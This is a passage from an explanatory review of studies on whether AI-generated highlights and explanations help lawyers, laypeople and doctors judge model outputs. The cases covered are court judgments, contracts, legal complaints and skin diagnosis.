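Here *x* is the list of numbers that represents the word and *b* is the filler. At 1 the word stays intact, and at 0 it disappears. MaRC then adjusts all the dials in small steps to make this total as low as possible:

$$-L(\tilde{x}) + L(\bar{x}) + \Omega_\lambda + \Omega_\sigma$$

*L* is the model's score for the predicted outcome, and *x̄* is the opposite mixture, which keeps what *x̃* blanks out. The first term rewards passages that produce the prediction by themselves. The second penalises leaving out text that would also produce it, and the third penalises keeping too much. The last pushes neighbouring words towards similar settings, so that MaRC tends to select passages instead of scattered words. Brinner and Zarrieß wanted passages because a reader who sees only the word "good", for example, cannot tell whether "not" came before it.

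ISR, the second method, comes from Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*. They had noticed that no attribution method works best on every text, so ISR tries several and chooses among them for each document. Namazov and colleagues adapted it to long cases:

1. Score every token with seven methods, including LIME, attention weights and, as one of the seven, random numbers.
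2. Collect runs of neighbouring tokens with above-average scores, from five tokens up to 2.5% of the document.
3. Blank out the candidate passages and measure how far the model's output moves.
4. Keep the combination of method and length that moves it most.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Namazov and colleagues measured faithfulness with the two usual tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. For example, suppose the model gives its predicted outcome a probability of 0.90 on the full text, 0.70 on the rationale alone, 0.50 on the text without the rationale, and 0.40 on a blank document.

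Sufficiency asks how much confidence survives when only the rationale *R* is left:

$$\text{Suff}(R) = 1 - \max\bigl(0,\; p_{\text{full}} - p_{R}\bigr)$$

This gives 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, which sounds high, but the blank document scores 0.50 on the same formula. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, therefore proposed rescaling it so that a blank document scores 0:

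$$\text{NormSuff}(R) = \frac{\text{Suff}(R) - \text{Suff}(\text{blank})}{1 - \text{Suff}(\text{blank})} = \frac{0.80-0.50}{0.50} = 0.60$$

Comprehensiveness asks how much confidence the model loses when the rationale goes, and the same rescaling applies:

$$\text{Comp}(R) = \max\bigl(0,\; p_{\text{full}} - p_{\text{without }R}\bigr), \qquad \text{NormComp}(R) = \frac{\text{Comp}(R)}{1-\text{Suff}(\text{blank})} = \frac{0.40}{0.50} = 0.80$$

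Blanking the whole document lowers the predicted probability by 0.50. Keeping only the rationale reverses 60% of that drop, and removing only the rationale causes 80% of it.

The table gives the real results for MaRC, ISR and three of the simpler methods, together with the model's F1 score on the altered texts. Lower values are better in the last column.

| Passages chosen by | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1 from passages alone | F1 without the passages |
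|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Attention weights | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC is far ahead in the first two columns, partly because it is designed to search for passages with exactly these two properties. ISR shows the same effect on a smaller scale. It picks passages by what happens when they are removed, and it clearly beats random selection on comprehensiveness but barely does on sufficiency.

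The F1 scores are less favorable to MaRC. Given only MaRC's passages, the model scored 0.58, not much better than with random passages. Removing random passages also cut its F1 from 0.77 to 0.54, which is close to guessing. The model apparently performs badly on text with gaps of any kind, a known weakness of tests that delete words. In a further test, the researchers retrained the model after each deletion so that it could adapt to the gaps. ISR then did better than MaRC, and attention weights did better than both.

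None of these numbers measures whether a passage is a good reason. Carton and colleagues found that passages chosen by people often score poorly on the same measures. In one example, someone marked "sits" and "laying" to explain why two sentences about a man on a couch contradict each other. These words had a sufficiency of 0.002 because the model had not learned that they conflict.

### What the second lawyer was shown

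For the expert test, Namazov and colleagues took ten cases in which the Court had found a violation, five under each article. One lawyer, Expert A, read the facts of each case but not the Court's reasoning. Expert A knew the article and the outcome, and selected the passages that supported that outcome.

Expert B, another lawyer, then judged 30 sets of passages, one each from Expert A, MaRC and ISR for every case. Expert B saw the passages without the surrounding text and decided whether each set as a whole supported the finding of a violation, and whether it was sufficient to conclude that one had occurred. Sufficiency here is a legal judgement, unrelated to the formula of the same name. Four legal experts had developed the guidelines over twelve pilot decisions.

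Nine of the ten ISR sets and seven of the ten MaRC sets failed on both questions. The researchers give no equivalent count for Expert A's passages but describe them as far more sufficient.

Many of the rejected passages were barely intelligible. ISR extracted "000. 8. on 28", "family. 12. on 15" and "gift. b. annulment" from a Russian case about a flat. Expert B commented on the set, "Random words, rationales do not make any sense at all."

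In the judgment, paragraph 7 ends with a price of 2,500,000 roubles and paragraph 8 begins "On 28 September 2006", so the passage "000. 8. on 28" consists of the end of a price, a paragraph number and part of a date. All 25 passages that ISR extracted from this case contain a full stop, and 16 contain a paragraph number or the letter of a heading. ISR seems to have been tracking punctuation and layout here, which is similar to the problem with "and" in the kidney-stone notes.

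Other passages started in a useful place but ended too soon. In a Slovak case, *Bul'ková*, ISR highlighted a passage saying that the applicant had filed a civil action with a district court, but the passage ended on the word "she". Expert A selected the same sentence and the next one, which explains that she wanted an order that the defendant sell her a flat, as he had promised in writing. Another ISR passage from that case says that the constitutional court reached a conclusion about her right to a hearing, but ends before stating it.

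Over the ten cases, Expert A selected less text than MaRC (3,959 tokens in 91 passages, compared with 5,183 tokens in 168), but chose whole paragraphs or long unbroken stretches that kept events in order. In fair-trial cases, the order of events is often the substance of the complaint, because a reader cannot judge a delay without knowing when each step happened.

### What a layperson would miss

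No laypeople took part in this experiment, so we can only infer how they would read the passages. They would surely reject "000. 8. on 28" as quickly as Expert B did. The risk is that they would accept passages that are readable and sound serious.

The flat case, *Malayevy v. Russia* (European Court of Human Rights, 2017), shows why. A man inherited a flat that his mother had bought. A Moscow court later annulled the sale because the seller had dementia and had not understood what he was doing, and ordered the man and his family to leave. ISR's passages include the words "annulment", "eviction" and "enforcement proceedings". To someone without legal training, these look like evidence that the state had wronged the family.

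The annulment was not a violation. The Court treated it as part of a dispute between private parties and found nothing arbitrary in how the Russian courts had handled it. The eviction did violate Article 8, because of how the Russian courts had ordered it and not simply because a family had lost its home. They had ordered it automatically, without weighing the family's housing needs against the seller's. This omission was the legal ground, and no highlight could show it, as with the missing electrocardiogram in the chest-pain example. But a lawyer who reads the full paragraph about the eviction order can notice it.

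Passages from a Hungarian case, *Vassallo*, carry a different risk, which is that a layperson could easily skip over the word "alleged" and take a complaint for a finding. In this case, a father in Spain wanted his children back after their mother had taken them to Hungary. Both MaRC and ISR selected the opening words about "the alleged failure of the hungarian authorities to conduct a swift examination", which state the complaint. Cases in which the Court finds no violation also begin with a complaint, so these words don't show how it ruled.

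ISR also picked out "the registration of the children in local communities", which sounds relevant in a case about children. The Hungarian courts had used the registration as evidence that the family lived in Spain, but the human rights question was how the authorities had handled the return. EAPIL's *ECtHR Finds that Hungary Breached Article 8 of the European Convention* (2023) explains that such procedures must make a swift return possible and give both parents contact with the child in the meantime. MaRC picked out a more relevant passage, on how Hungary's constitutional court suspended the return orders and later cancelled the earlier decisions, but the passage ended at "on the grounds that" and so left out the court's reasons.

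Namazov and colleagues tested whether three language models, all released in 2024 or earlier, could stand in for Expert B. One of them, Gemma 2, rejected the passages from *Malayevy*, as Expert B had, but for a mistaken reason. The reason in its output was that the passages described a property dispute and an eviction, which did not interfere with private or family life. Article 8 also protects the home, and the Russian government itself had accepted that the eviction interfered with it. A layperson who knew only the article's short title could make the same mistake.

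### How far ten cases go

Ten cases are too few for the difference between ISR's nine failures and MaRC's seven to mean much. The high failure rate of both methods is more certain, partly because an earlier round with other cases also produced poor results. In that round, the legal experts judged passages one at a time, and a majority found that 13 of MaRC's 159 passages and 8 of ISR's 170 supported the outcome. Namazov and colleagues dropped this measure because a single passage conveys so little, but the results make it unlikely that Expert B was unusually strict.

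Lawyers disagree about which facts matter. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023), two specialists in human rights law marked the relevant words in 40 cases from the same court. Their agreement averaged 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and it was lower for Article 6. A different lawyer in Expert B's place might therefore have accepted a few more sets. However, Expert B mostly objected that the passages were incomprehensible, a judgment that depends less on legal opinion.

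The test was also harsh in that Expert B saw only the highlighted passages, without the text around them. A lawyer with the full document could read the sentences around a highlight, so even the single word "eviction" could lead to the right paragraph. The results show that the passages fail as reasons on their own, but not whether they would help someone navigate a long case. Expert B could probably also tell which sets came from software, because those were in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation.

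The Court had found a violation in all ten cases, so the study did not show whether a well-formed passage could persuade a lawyer to accept a wrong prediction. The material also contained only facts, while the Court relies on precedent and legal argument as well. Some sets may have been insufficient because the facts alone could not settle the case.

The experiment does not show whether the fault lay with MaRC and ISR or with LEGAL-BERT, which may actually rely on full stops and paragraph numbers. Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, found some evidence that the model is at fault. They used two other attribution methods on cases from the same court, and the scores barely correlated with the paragraphs that the judges cited (0.094 at most). They also removed legal concepts from the model's internal numbers, which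 made no significant difference to its predictions. However, their test for the concepts often failed to detect them even before the removal, which weakens this second result.

In one custody case, their model correctly predicted that the applicant had received a fair trial. In one explanation, the highest-scoring paragraph supported this prediction because it described his failure to submit documents. They read the second-ranked paragraph as suggesting a violation. A layperson could see that both paragraphs concerned the dispute, but would need some legal knowledge to notice that they supported opposite outcomes.

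### Whole paragraphs, and wrong labels

Extracting whole paragraphs avoids the clipped sentences. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues had already done this with cases from the same court in *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (2021), but for an easier task. Their model predicted which articles the applicant would claim the state had violated, rather than what the Court decided. It first selected about 30% of the paragraphs and then predicted from those.

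A legal expert marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 cases. For each case, the researchers took the same number of the model's highest-ranked paragraphs and counted how many the expert had also marked. On average, the best version of the model matched 53.6%, compared with 35.1% for a random choice. Xu and colleagues warn that comparing whole paragraphs can overstate agreement, because a model gets credit for the right paragraph even if it responded to an irrelevant word there. When they compared individual words, the models they tested agreed with their two specialists only slightly more than expected by chance.

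The paragraphs that the 2021 model wrongly selected were at least readable, which could make them more misleading for a layperson. The model tended to treat mentions of health problems and medical examinations as support for a claim of torture or ill-treatment, even without concrete evidence. Most people would probably find such a paragraph convincing. Chalkidis and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the selections because they lacked the resources. Such tests are expensive, and the one with Experts A and B cost thousands of euros.

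A lack of legal knowledge can also introduce errors before anyone trains a model. Namazov and colleagues checked older datasets and found that one from 2019 labelled 3,549 training cases as non-violations, but only 652 of those labels were correct. In 2,612 of the cases, the Court had declared the application inadmissible, for instance because the applicant had not first tried the courts in their own country. The Court had therefore never considered whether there was a violation. In others, the Court had found a violation, but the automatic keyword search missed the wording.

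To a programmer, "the Court did not find a violation" and "the Court found no violation" may look like the same label. A model trained on the 2019 data would partly learn to recognise applications that the Court had turned away, and a faithful highlight would mark the signs that an application had been turned away. The dataset that Chalkidis and colleagues released in 2021 was much cleaner. In its training data, 726 of the 762 non-violation labels were correct.

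## Contracts, domain names and complaints: whether highlights help people decide

The lawyer who rejected software-selected passages from human rights cases saw them without the rest of the document. Most software shows the whole text and colours parts of it, so a badly cut highlight does less harm because the reader can still read the rest of the sentence. Several experiments have timed and scored people reading legal documents highlighted this way. Most participants had some legal training, so the results are better evidence of how trained readers use highlights than of how laypeople do.

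### Domain-name disputes

When someone registers a web address that resembles a company's brand, the company can complain to the World Intellectual Property Organization, whose panels decide whether to transfer the address. In *Scalable and explainable legal prediction*, Branting, Pfeifer and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict these decisions and used its attention weights to highlight the text of each case. In a test with 61 people, the highlights did not demonstrably improve speed or accuracy.

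A test with 61 people can miss a modest benefit, so this does not prove that the highlights were useless. The rules for these disputes suggest why they might add little, though. To win, the company has to establish three things:

- The address is identical or confusingly similar to a trademark in which the company has rights.
- The holder has no rights or legitimate interests in the address.
- The holder registered the address in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

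The policy sets out four specific factors for "bad faith", one of which is seeking commercial gain from confusion with the company's trademark. A reader who does not know these factors and takes the phrase to mean ordinary dishonesty cannot tell which highlighted facts bear on the decision. The second requirement can also depend on the file never mentioning a genuine business under the name, and highlights cannot mark what is missing from the text.

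Branting and colleagues also developed an alternative that supplies some of this knowledge. People label sentences in a sample of decisions by the legal point they concern, such as "complainant owns trademark" or "prior business use", and software extends the labels to other cases. Readers can learn from a label why a sentence matters in law, which they cannot learn from a colour that marks only the weight the model gave it.

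### Two editors and 206 law students

A complaint is the document that opens an American lawsuit and sets out what the plaintiff accuses the defendant of. At Thomson Reuters, a model now drafts short summaries of these accusations, and editors trained as lawyers correct them for publication. Norkute, Herger and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Explainable AI*, tried two kinds of highlights to speed up the editors' checking. Attention highlights shaded the words of the complaint according to the weight the model gave them while writing. Source highlights marked the sentences whose wording was closest to the finished summary.

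Only two editors took part. They tried attention highlights in one round and source highlights in another three weeks later, and in both rounds they also worked without highlights. The table gives the median seconds per summary, and each median is based on 11 summaries.

| Editor | Attention highlights, round 1 | No highlights, round 1 | Source highlights, round 2 | No highlights, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
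| First | 73.3 | 131.7 | 117.0 | 72.2 |
| Second | 83.5 | 170.7 | 129.5 | 128.0 |

In the first round, both editors worked much faster with attention highlights. Practice cannot explain this for the first editor, who used the highlights before working without them. But in the second round, the same editor needed 72.2 seconds without highlights, slightly less than with attention highlights three weeks earlier. Either the later cases were easier or the editor had sped up, and with so few cases it is hard to know how much of the first-round gain came from the highlights.

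Both editors said the attention highlights made them more confident in the drafts. The many shades of blue gave them the impression that the system had processed the whole case, which, one said, "even if it got it wrong made me trust it more". One felt sure that a case involved no injuries, assuming the shading would have marked them.

That inference is risky because the model had attention weights for only the first 4,800 tokens of a complaint, and the software left everything after that uncoloured. Complaints can run to 100 pages, so an injury described on page 60 would have no shading, however serious it was. Norkute and colleagues note that the accusations usually come early, so the limit may seldom make a summary worse. Still, although these trained lawyers had worked with the editorial tool for more than ten years, legal experience does not help anyone work out where the attention weights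 end.

The time savings are also hard to judge because the study did not measure the quality of the edited summaries. An editor who trusts a draft more may check it less. In at least one case, though, the highlights helped an editor catch a mistake. The draft described a car accident, but the case was about insurance, and the highlighted passages were relevant enough for the editor to notice and correct the error.

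In *Effects of XAI on Legal Process*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2023) tested attention highlights from the same model on a much larger group. They recruited 206 students from nine American law schools, about half of them in their first year, and asked them to answer questions about three complaints. The students had the highlights, the model's summary, both or neither. The paper compares the two groups that had the summary, one with highlights and one without.

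Every second, the software recorded the top and bottom lines visible on each student's screen. The researchers used this to calculate the share of reading time spent on each part of the complaint. For all three complaints, students with and without highlights divided their time in nearly the same way, and neither group's reading time closely followed the colours.

The measurement is too coarse to show that the students ignored the highlights. A screen holds many lines, so a student who jumped from one dark word to the next within a screen would look the same as one who read every line. In one of the three complaints, the students with highlights also moved more steadily through the text from beginning to end.

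A second paper on the same students makes it unlikely that they ignored the colours. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), students who had only the highlights finished about 30% faster than students with no help, and the researchers found no loss of quality. The summary alone made no difference, and students with both gained less than those with highlights alone.

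The fastest group saw highlights on the words that had most influenced a summary, but not the summary itself. The students must have used the highlights to find the important parts of the text. That is useful, but it requires no understanding of the model and shows little about whether highlights help people judge a model's output.

Many of the questions also suited this use. One asked for the state in which a company had an address for receiving legal papers, which students could answer by finding the right line. The highlights made no measurable difference when the researchers asked whether the plaintiff should win. Two attorneys both considered the summaries of 58 out of 100 complaints ready to publish, and the researchers chose only from these, so no student had to notice that the model had made a mistake.

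### Checking claims against contracts

Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, did include wrong predictions. Their participants read non-disclosure agreements, contracts in which a party promises to keep information secret. For each contract, they decided whether the text supported, contradicted or did not address a single claim, for example that the recipient may copy some of the information in some circumstances.

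The model was Flan-T5-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, which the researchers had fine-tuned on this task. It was wrong on 11.3% of the test items. The researchers recruited participants through an online platform, and all had degrees in administration and law and worked in legal functions. Participants also had to pass an entrance test, but anyone who read the contract could answer its questions, so it screened for attention more than for legal skill.

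Each participant had up to six contracts. For the group that saw highlights, every contract involved the same steps:

1. Answer a simple question about the contract within three minutes, as a check on attention.
2. Read the claim and begin assessing it. After a delay of 30 to 70 seconds, a button became available that revealed the model's answer and its confidence.
3. Give a first answer, no sooner than 90 seconds and no later than seven minutes after starting.
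4. See the contract again with the most influential 5%, 10% or 20% of its words coloured, and answer a second time.
5. Receive feedback on what the answer would mean for an imaginary client.

The delays were meant to make people think before they looked at the model's answer. Comparing the answers from steps 3 and 4 shows what changed after the highlights appeared.

The highlights came from Input×Gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a word, then multiplies this sensitivity by the numbers themselves. Unlike LIME and occlusion, it deletes no words, so it does not depend on how the model handles text with words missing. But it describes only the model's response to very small changes, and deleting a whole clause might have a very different effect.

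Five groups worked under different conditions. The researchers gave every group after the first an imaginary job as a legal assistant, a fictitious record of past mistakes and a "don't know" option to make the decisions feel more real.

| What the group had | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer and confidence on request | 76.0% | 28.1% |
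| The same, with role, record and "don't know" option | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| The same as the second group, plus feedback | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| The same as the third group, plus highlights | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| The same as the third group, plus influential training examples | 86.3% | 15.4% |

With highlights added to the feedback, people answered correctly slightly more often when the model was right (87.0% compared with 84.2%) but much less often when it was wrong (14.8% compared with 26.9%). They seem to have relied too much on the model.

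The samples are too small to establish that. The two percentages for wrong predictions are consistent with 7 correct answers out of 26 and 4 out of 27, a difference of three answers. If highlights had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time. The second group scored only 14.3% without any highlights, so a score can be this low without them. The feedback and highlights groups also worked on different pairs of claims and contracts, and one set of wrong predictions may have been harder to spot than the other.

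There is clearer evidence that people disregarded the model's help than that it harmed their decisions. In the three groups without explanations, people revealed the model's answer for only 3.3 to 3.8 of the six contracts on average. No group did as well as the model alone, so anyone who had revealed and copied its answer every time would probably have scored higher.

### Before and after the highlights

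Comparing participants' first and second answers is more direct than comparing group averages. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues published a breakdown of 377 judgements, which seems to combine the group that saw highlights with the group that saw training examples.

| First answer | Model | Judgements | Changes after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 46 | 11 people switched to the right answer |
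| Right | Right | 323 | 15 people switched to a wrong answer |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 3 people switched to a wrong answer |

After seeing an explanation, 11 people corrected a mistake and 18 made a new one. The breakdown leaves out judgements in which both the person and the model were wrong at first, and some of those people may have then found the right answer. The study also had no group that took a second look without an explanation, so some of these changes might have happened anyway.

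The explanations had very little effect. When the model was right and the person was wrong, which is when help is most useful, about three quarters of people stayed wrong, and most of those were exactly as confident as before. It is unclear from the answers alone whether they ignored the explanation or read it carefully and found it unconvincing.

The confidence figure beside the model's answer was no more useful as a warning, because it had no clear relation to whether the model was right, even after a statistical adjustment meant to create one. The medical experts in Carvallo and colleagues' study had found such a figure helpful, but the model in that study was almost always right. A person checking contracts could not tell from the display that the figure was so uninformative in this case.

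### The right clause and the wrong answer

In a second, smaller study, 43 people judged claims that the model had got wrong, and the instructions warned them that it had probably made a mistake. Despite this warning, only 34.2% of their 73 judgements were correct.

In 56 of the 73 judgements, the model wrongly predicted support or contradiction when, according to the dataset, the contract did not mention the matter. The highlights still coloured some part of the contract in these cases, and a reader may well assume that coloured text settles the question.

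Sometimes the dataset seems to have been wrong. One claim was that the recipient could keep some confidential information even after returning or destroying the rest. The contract let either party demand its information back, along with a written statement that the recipient had not knowingly kept any. The dataset labeled the claim as not mentioned in the contract, but the model and the participant both answered that the contract contradicted it. A researcher who reread the contract agreed with them.

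The highlights had guided the participant to the relevant part of the contract. But they could not show whether a duty to return everything on request rules out keeping something, because that is a question of legal interpretation. Someone without legal training might find the clause just as quickly and still not know what to conclude.

The same researcher reviewed 29 judgements and changed the dataset's answer in 11 of them, which raised the participants' score on the 29 from 34.9% to 79.4%. The new score is probably too high, because the researcher changed an answer only when the participant's reasoning was convincing. But the corrections also cast doubt on the first study's figures for wrong predictions. If the dataset contained similar errors there, some of the people who appeared to accept a wrong prediction had read the contract correctly.

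Participants commented on how they had used the explanations for 55 of the 73 judgements. In about half of these comments, they described using the coloured passages to find relevant clauses, even though the model's answer counted as wrong each time. Others were less pleased, and one complained that "looking at the highlighted sections wasted a lot of time". On average, participants rated the explanations' influence on their decisions between slight and moderate.

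Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues conclude that the model often finds the right evidence but predicts the wrong answer from it, and that people should know this. The advice is sensible, though it rests on participants' reports, not on a test of whether they found clauses faster. In the first study, participants could also search the contract for keywords, which may find many of the same clauses. The researchers suggest comparing the model's highlights with simpler ones that mark any words the claim and the contract share. If the simpler highlights worked as well, the model's highlights would help people navigate the contract but add nothing as explanations.

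A lawyer can use a highlighted clause to start checking an answer. A layperson is more likely to accept the answer without checking further, since a clause about returning information looks like good support for any answer about returning information. This is a guess, because everyone in the study had a relevant degree.

### Italian judges and a proposed rent

People can also become more confident after an explanation without having better grounds for it. *Artificial Intelligence and Renegotiation of Commercial Lease Contracts Affected by Pandemic-Related Contingencies* (Parton, D'Ovidio and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that proposes how far an Italian court should reduce the rent of a business that lost income during the COVID-19 lockdowns. The model works from facts about the case, such as the monthly rent and the share of income lost, so the paper provides evidence about scored facts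 rather than highlighted words.

They showed an invented case and the model's decision to 138 people with legal backgrounds, including judges, lawyers, scholars and law students. The participants rated how much they agreed with the decision on a scale from 1 to 5. They then saw the three facts with the largest SHAP scores and rated their confidence in the decision on the same scale. Judges' confidence rose markedly, while that of some other groups hardly changed.

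The survey does not show whether the judges were right to become more confident, because participants saw only one case and the proposed reduction was not compared with an independent correct answer. The judges also gave the highest ratings on every question, including how well the case was presented, so some of their enthusiasm may have been for the project as a whole.

The explanation was also bound to sound reasonable to a judge. Legal scholars and a small group of judges had chosen the model's 25 input facts, and 30 judges had set the rent reductions it was trained on. SHAP could therefore pick out only facts that lawyers already considered relevant. As might be expected, lost income, support payments and the monthly rent accounted for more than 71% of the model's output across all cases.

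It is harder to judge whether the amount is right. On average, the model's figure differed from the judges' by about 11 percentage points. In one of the training cases, the rent was €5,600 a month and the tenant wanted a reduction for nine months, so an error of that size would shift about €5,500 from one party to the other. A judge cannot work out the size of this error from seeing that lost income had the largest score. The doctors in Han and colleagues' study likewise trusted models more when their heat maps were plausible.

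The project leaves the final decision to the judge, and a confident judge may still decide well. But higher confidence helps only if it rises more for good proposals than for bad ones. To test this, the researchers would have needed to show some cases in which the model's proposal was clearly wrong.

### What laypeople need from a judgment

People who have been through a court case often have to make sense of the judgment without legal training. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 such people in China for *JudgmentLens* and interviewed six of them. Half of those surveyed rated their judgment 4 or 5 out of 5 for difficulty. Respondents most often had trouble with the rulings on which evidence the court would admit (24 people), the references to statutes (23) and the court's reasoning (22). Twenty-nine said the difficulty had left them anxious, helpless or dissatisfied.

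Definitions alone did not meet their needs. One man had asked general-purpose AI systems about the judgment in a case he had lost. They explained the legal terms, but he wanted to know why the judge had found his screenshots of a transfer insufficient. Answering that means connecting the screenshots, a rule about evidence and the outcome, which may be many pages apart in the judgment. Highlighting all three would not help someone who could not see how they were related.

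Chen and colleagues built a reading program to address this problem. One display is a table listing each item of evidence, what it was meant to prove, whether and why the court accepted or rejected it, and how it affected the ruling. Each entry links to the judgment, where the program highlights the supporting passage. The reader therefore starts with an explanation and uses the highlight to check it, rather than having to work out an explanation from the highlight, as in the other experiments.

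Sixteen people without legal training tested the program by reading two theft judgments of about 14,000 characters each, one with the program and the other as an ordinary PDF.

| Average result | PDF | Reading program |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 14.69 minutes | 10.44 minutes |
| Own rating of understanding, out of 7 | 3.95 | 5.45 |
| Score on comprehension questions, out of 10 | 7.75 | 8.81 |

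The differences in time and self-rated understanding were statistically significant, but the difference in measured comprehension was not (p = 0.073). With only 16 people, the test could easily have missed a real gain of about one point. As with the QCancer displays, people's sense of having understood is not good evidence that they did. Because the researchers had already checked the program's facts and links by hand, the test does not show whether laypeople would use the highlights to catch an error.

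The program labels some answers with "AI Confidence", which describes how well passages in the judgment support the answer, not the probability that the answer is correct. A layperson would probably mistake it for that probability, and a lawyer might too.

Afterwards, the same people read a third judgment as a PDF with help from DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. The scores are not comparable because this part came last for everyone and used a different case. One participant struggled to ask anything useful because "I did not know which points were important". A lawyer would know to ask whether the court had accepted the valuation of the stolen goods. Participants rated the plain PDF easiest to verify, at 5.50 out of 7, compared with 4.63 for the reading program and 3.63 for the chatbot. One reported going back to the PDF to check DeepSeek's answers, and said this was not the same as analysing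 the case.

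## Skin diagnosis: how explanations affect the public and doctors when the AI is wrong

The experiments on legal documents included too few wrong predictions to show whether explanations lead people to accept a model's mistakes. A much larger experiment on skin diagnosis measured this directly. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care doctors to name skin diseases from photographs. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and the 2025 preprint gives the detailed figures. The participants judged images, but one group read the AI's reasons as text.

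### Two wrong predictions in every twelve

Each layperson judged 12 photographs from a pool divided evenly between melanomas and moles. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two for every person, which was close to its real accuracy. Each person saw the AI's predictions in one of four displays:

- Prediction only: the predicted label and the model's confidence in it.
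- Heat map: laid over the photograph.
- Similar images: three photographs from the training data that had the predicted label.
- Text: a short list of reasons written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images.

A separate network made the diagnosis, and the researchers gave its label to GPT-4V to explain. The text therefore supported the label whether it was right or wrong, as Hou and Wang's rationales did. The similar images were also one-sided, since all three showed the condition the AI had named.

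Half the participants judged each photograph on their own, then saw the AI's output and judged again. The other half saw the AI's output from the start and later reconsidered with it hidden. The before-and-after figures must come from the first half, because the others never judged a photograph before seeing the AI's output. That leaves roughly 80 laypeople per display.

### Laypeople's gains and losses

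Laypeople's overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI's help, but it fell sharply on the photographs that the AI got wrong. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

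Adding the heat map to the prediction made almost no difference. People who saw it gained 0.9 points more when the AI was right and lost 0.7 points more when it was wrong, and both differences could easily be due to chance. Most of the over-reliance came from the prediction itself, since people who saw it without an explanation lost 14.6 points when it was wrong.

Text explanations had the largest effect, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because each person saw only two wrong predictions. Compared with showing the prediction alone, neither the extra gain from text (4.8 points) nor the extra loss (6.5 points) was statistically significant on its own. The combined effect was significant, with a gap between the two changes of 34.5 points with text and 23.2 with the prediction alone (p = 0.032). This supports the conclusion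 that text made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong.

Whether that helps depends on how often the AI is right. If people always reacted as they did here, text explanations would raise their accuracy only when the AI was right more than 61% of the time, since 21.1 ÷ (13.4 + 21.1) = 0.61. The threshold for the prediction alone is about 63%. If the AI were right half the time, people would lose about 3 points from seeing only its predictions and about 4 from seeing both its predictions and its reasons. These figures are rough, because real users might trust a poor model less once they noticed its mistakes. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* similarly quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the public did better overall because the team had managed to train a very good model.

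Nearly all of the improvement was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points, so the AI helped people avoid some false alarms. Accuracy on melanomas rose by 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### A checklist that laypeople had just learned

Before the task, the researchers taught the laypeople the ABCDE rule, a checklist for melanoma: asymmetry, an irregular border, uneven colour, a large diameter, and evolution (change over time). They also told GPT-4V to follow this rule when explaining a prediction to a layperson, so its explanations used terms the laypeople had just learned.

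In one example, the AI misclassified a dysplastic naevus, an unusual-looking but benign mole, as a melanoma. The explanation was that one half of the mole did not match the other. According to Xu and colleagues, the explanations rarely included features that were absent, but they often included ones that were only partly present or hard to see. A layperson could see some asymmetry in the photograph and conclude that the explanation was right, but lacked the experience to know how much asymmetry a harmless mole can have. The people who judged unfamiliar Kannada digits had the same problem.

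Text explanations were persuasive even when they were poor. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for accuracy and usefulness. When the AI was right but its explanation was rated poor, laypeople who saw text gained about 11 points more than those who saw heat maps. This did no harm here, since the AI was right, but it suggests that people were not weighing the quality of the reasons.

Xu and colleagues attribute the effect to fluency. A text connects what is visible to a conclusion, whereas a heat map leaves the viewer to do this. Another possible cause is that the text followed the ABCDE checklist, which the laypeople had learned, point by point, while a coloured patch has no obvious relation to it. Han and colleagues found that teaching students one rule was enough to make them trust butterfly heat maps that fitted it. To separate the two causes, Xu and colleagues would have needed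 a text that did not use the checklist, or laypeople who had not learned it.

### Doctors with little accuracy to lose

The doctors had a much harder task because they had to type up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, choosing freely among hundreds of diseases. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare lymphoma of the skin. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. Without its help, the doctors' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time.

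The first diagnosis improved with all four displays, by 25.8 points with the prediction only, 21.6 with the heat map, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with text. This order matches Zewe's report that clinicians performed best without any explanation, but the difference between the best and worst displays was not statistically significant.

When the AI was wrong, the doctors' accuracy hardly changed, whichever display they saw. Xu and colleagues call the doctors resilient and suggest that they check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while laypeople use the explanation to form one. This is plausible, but the figures cannot establish it, for two reasons.

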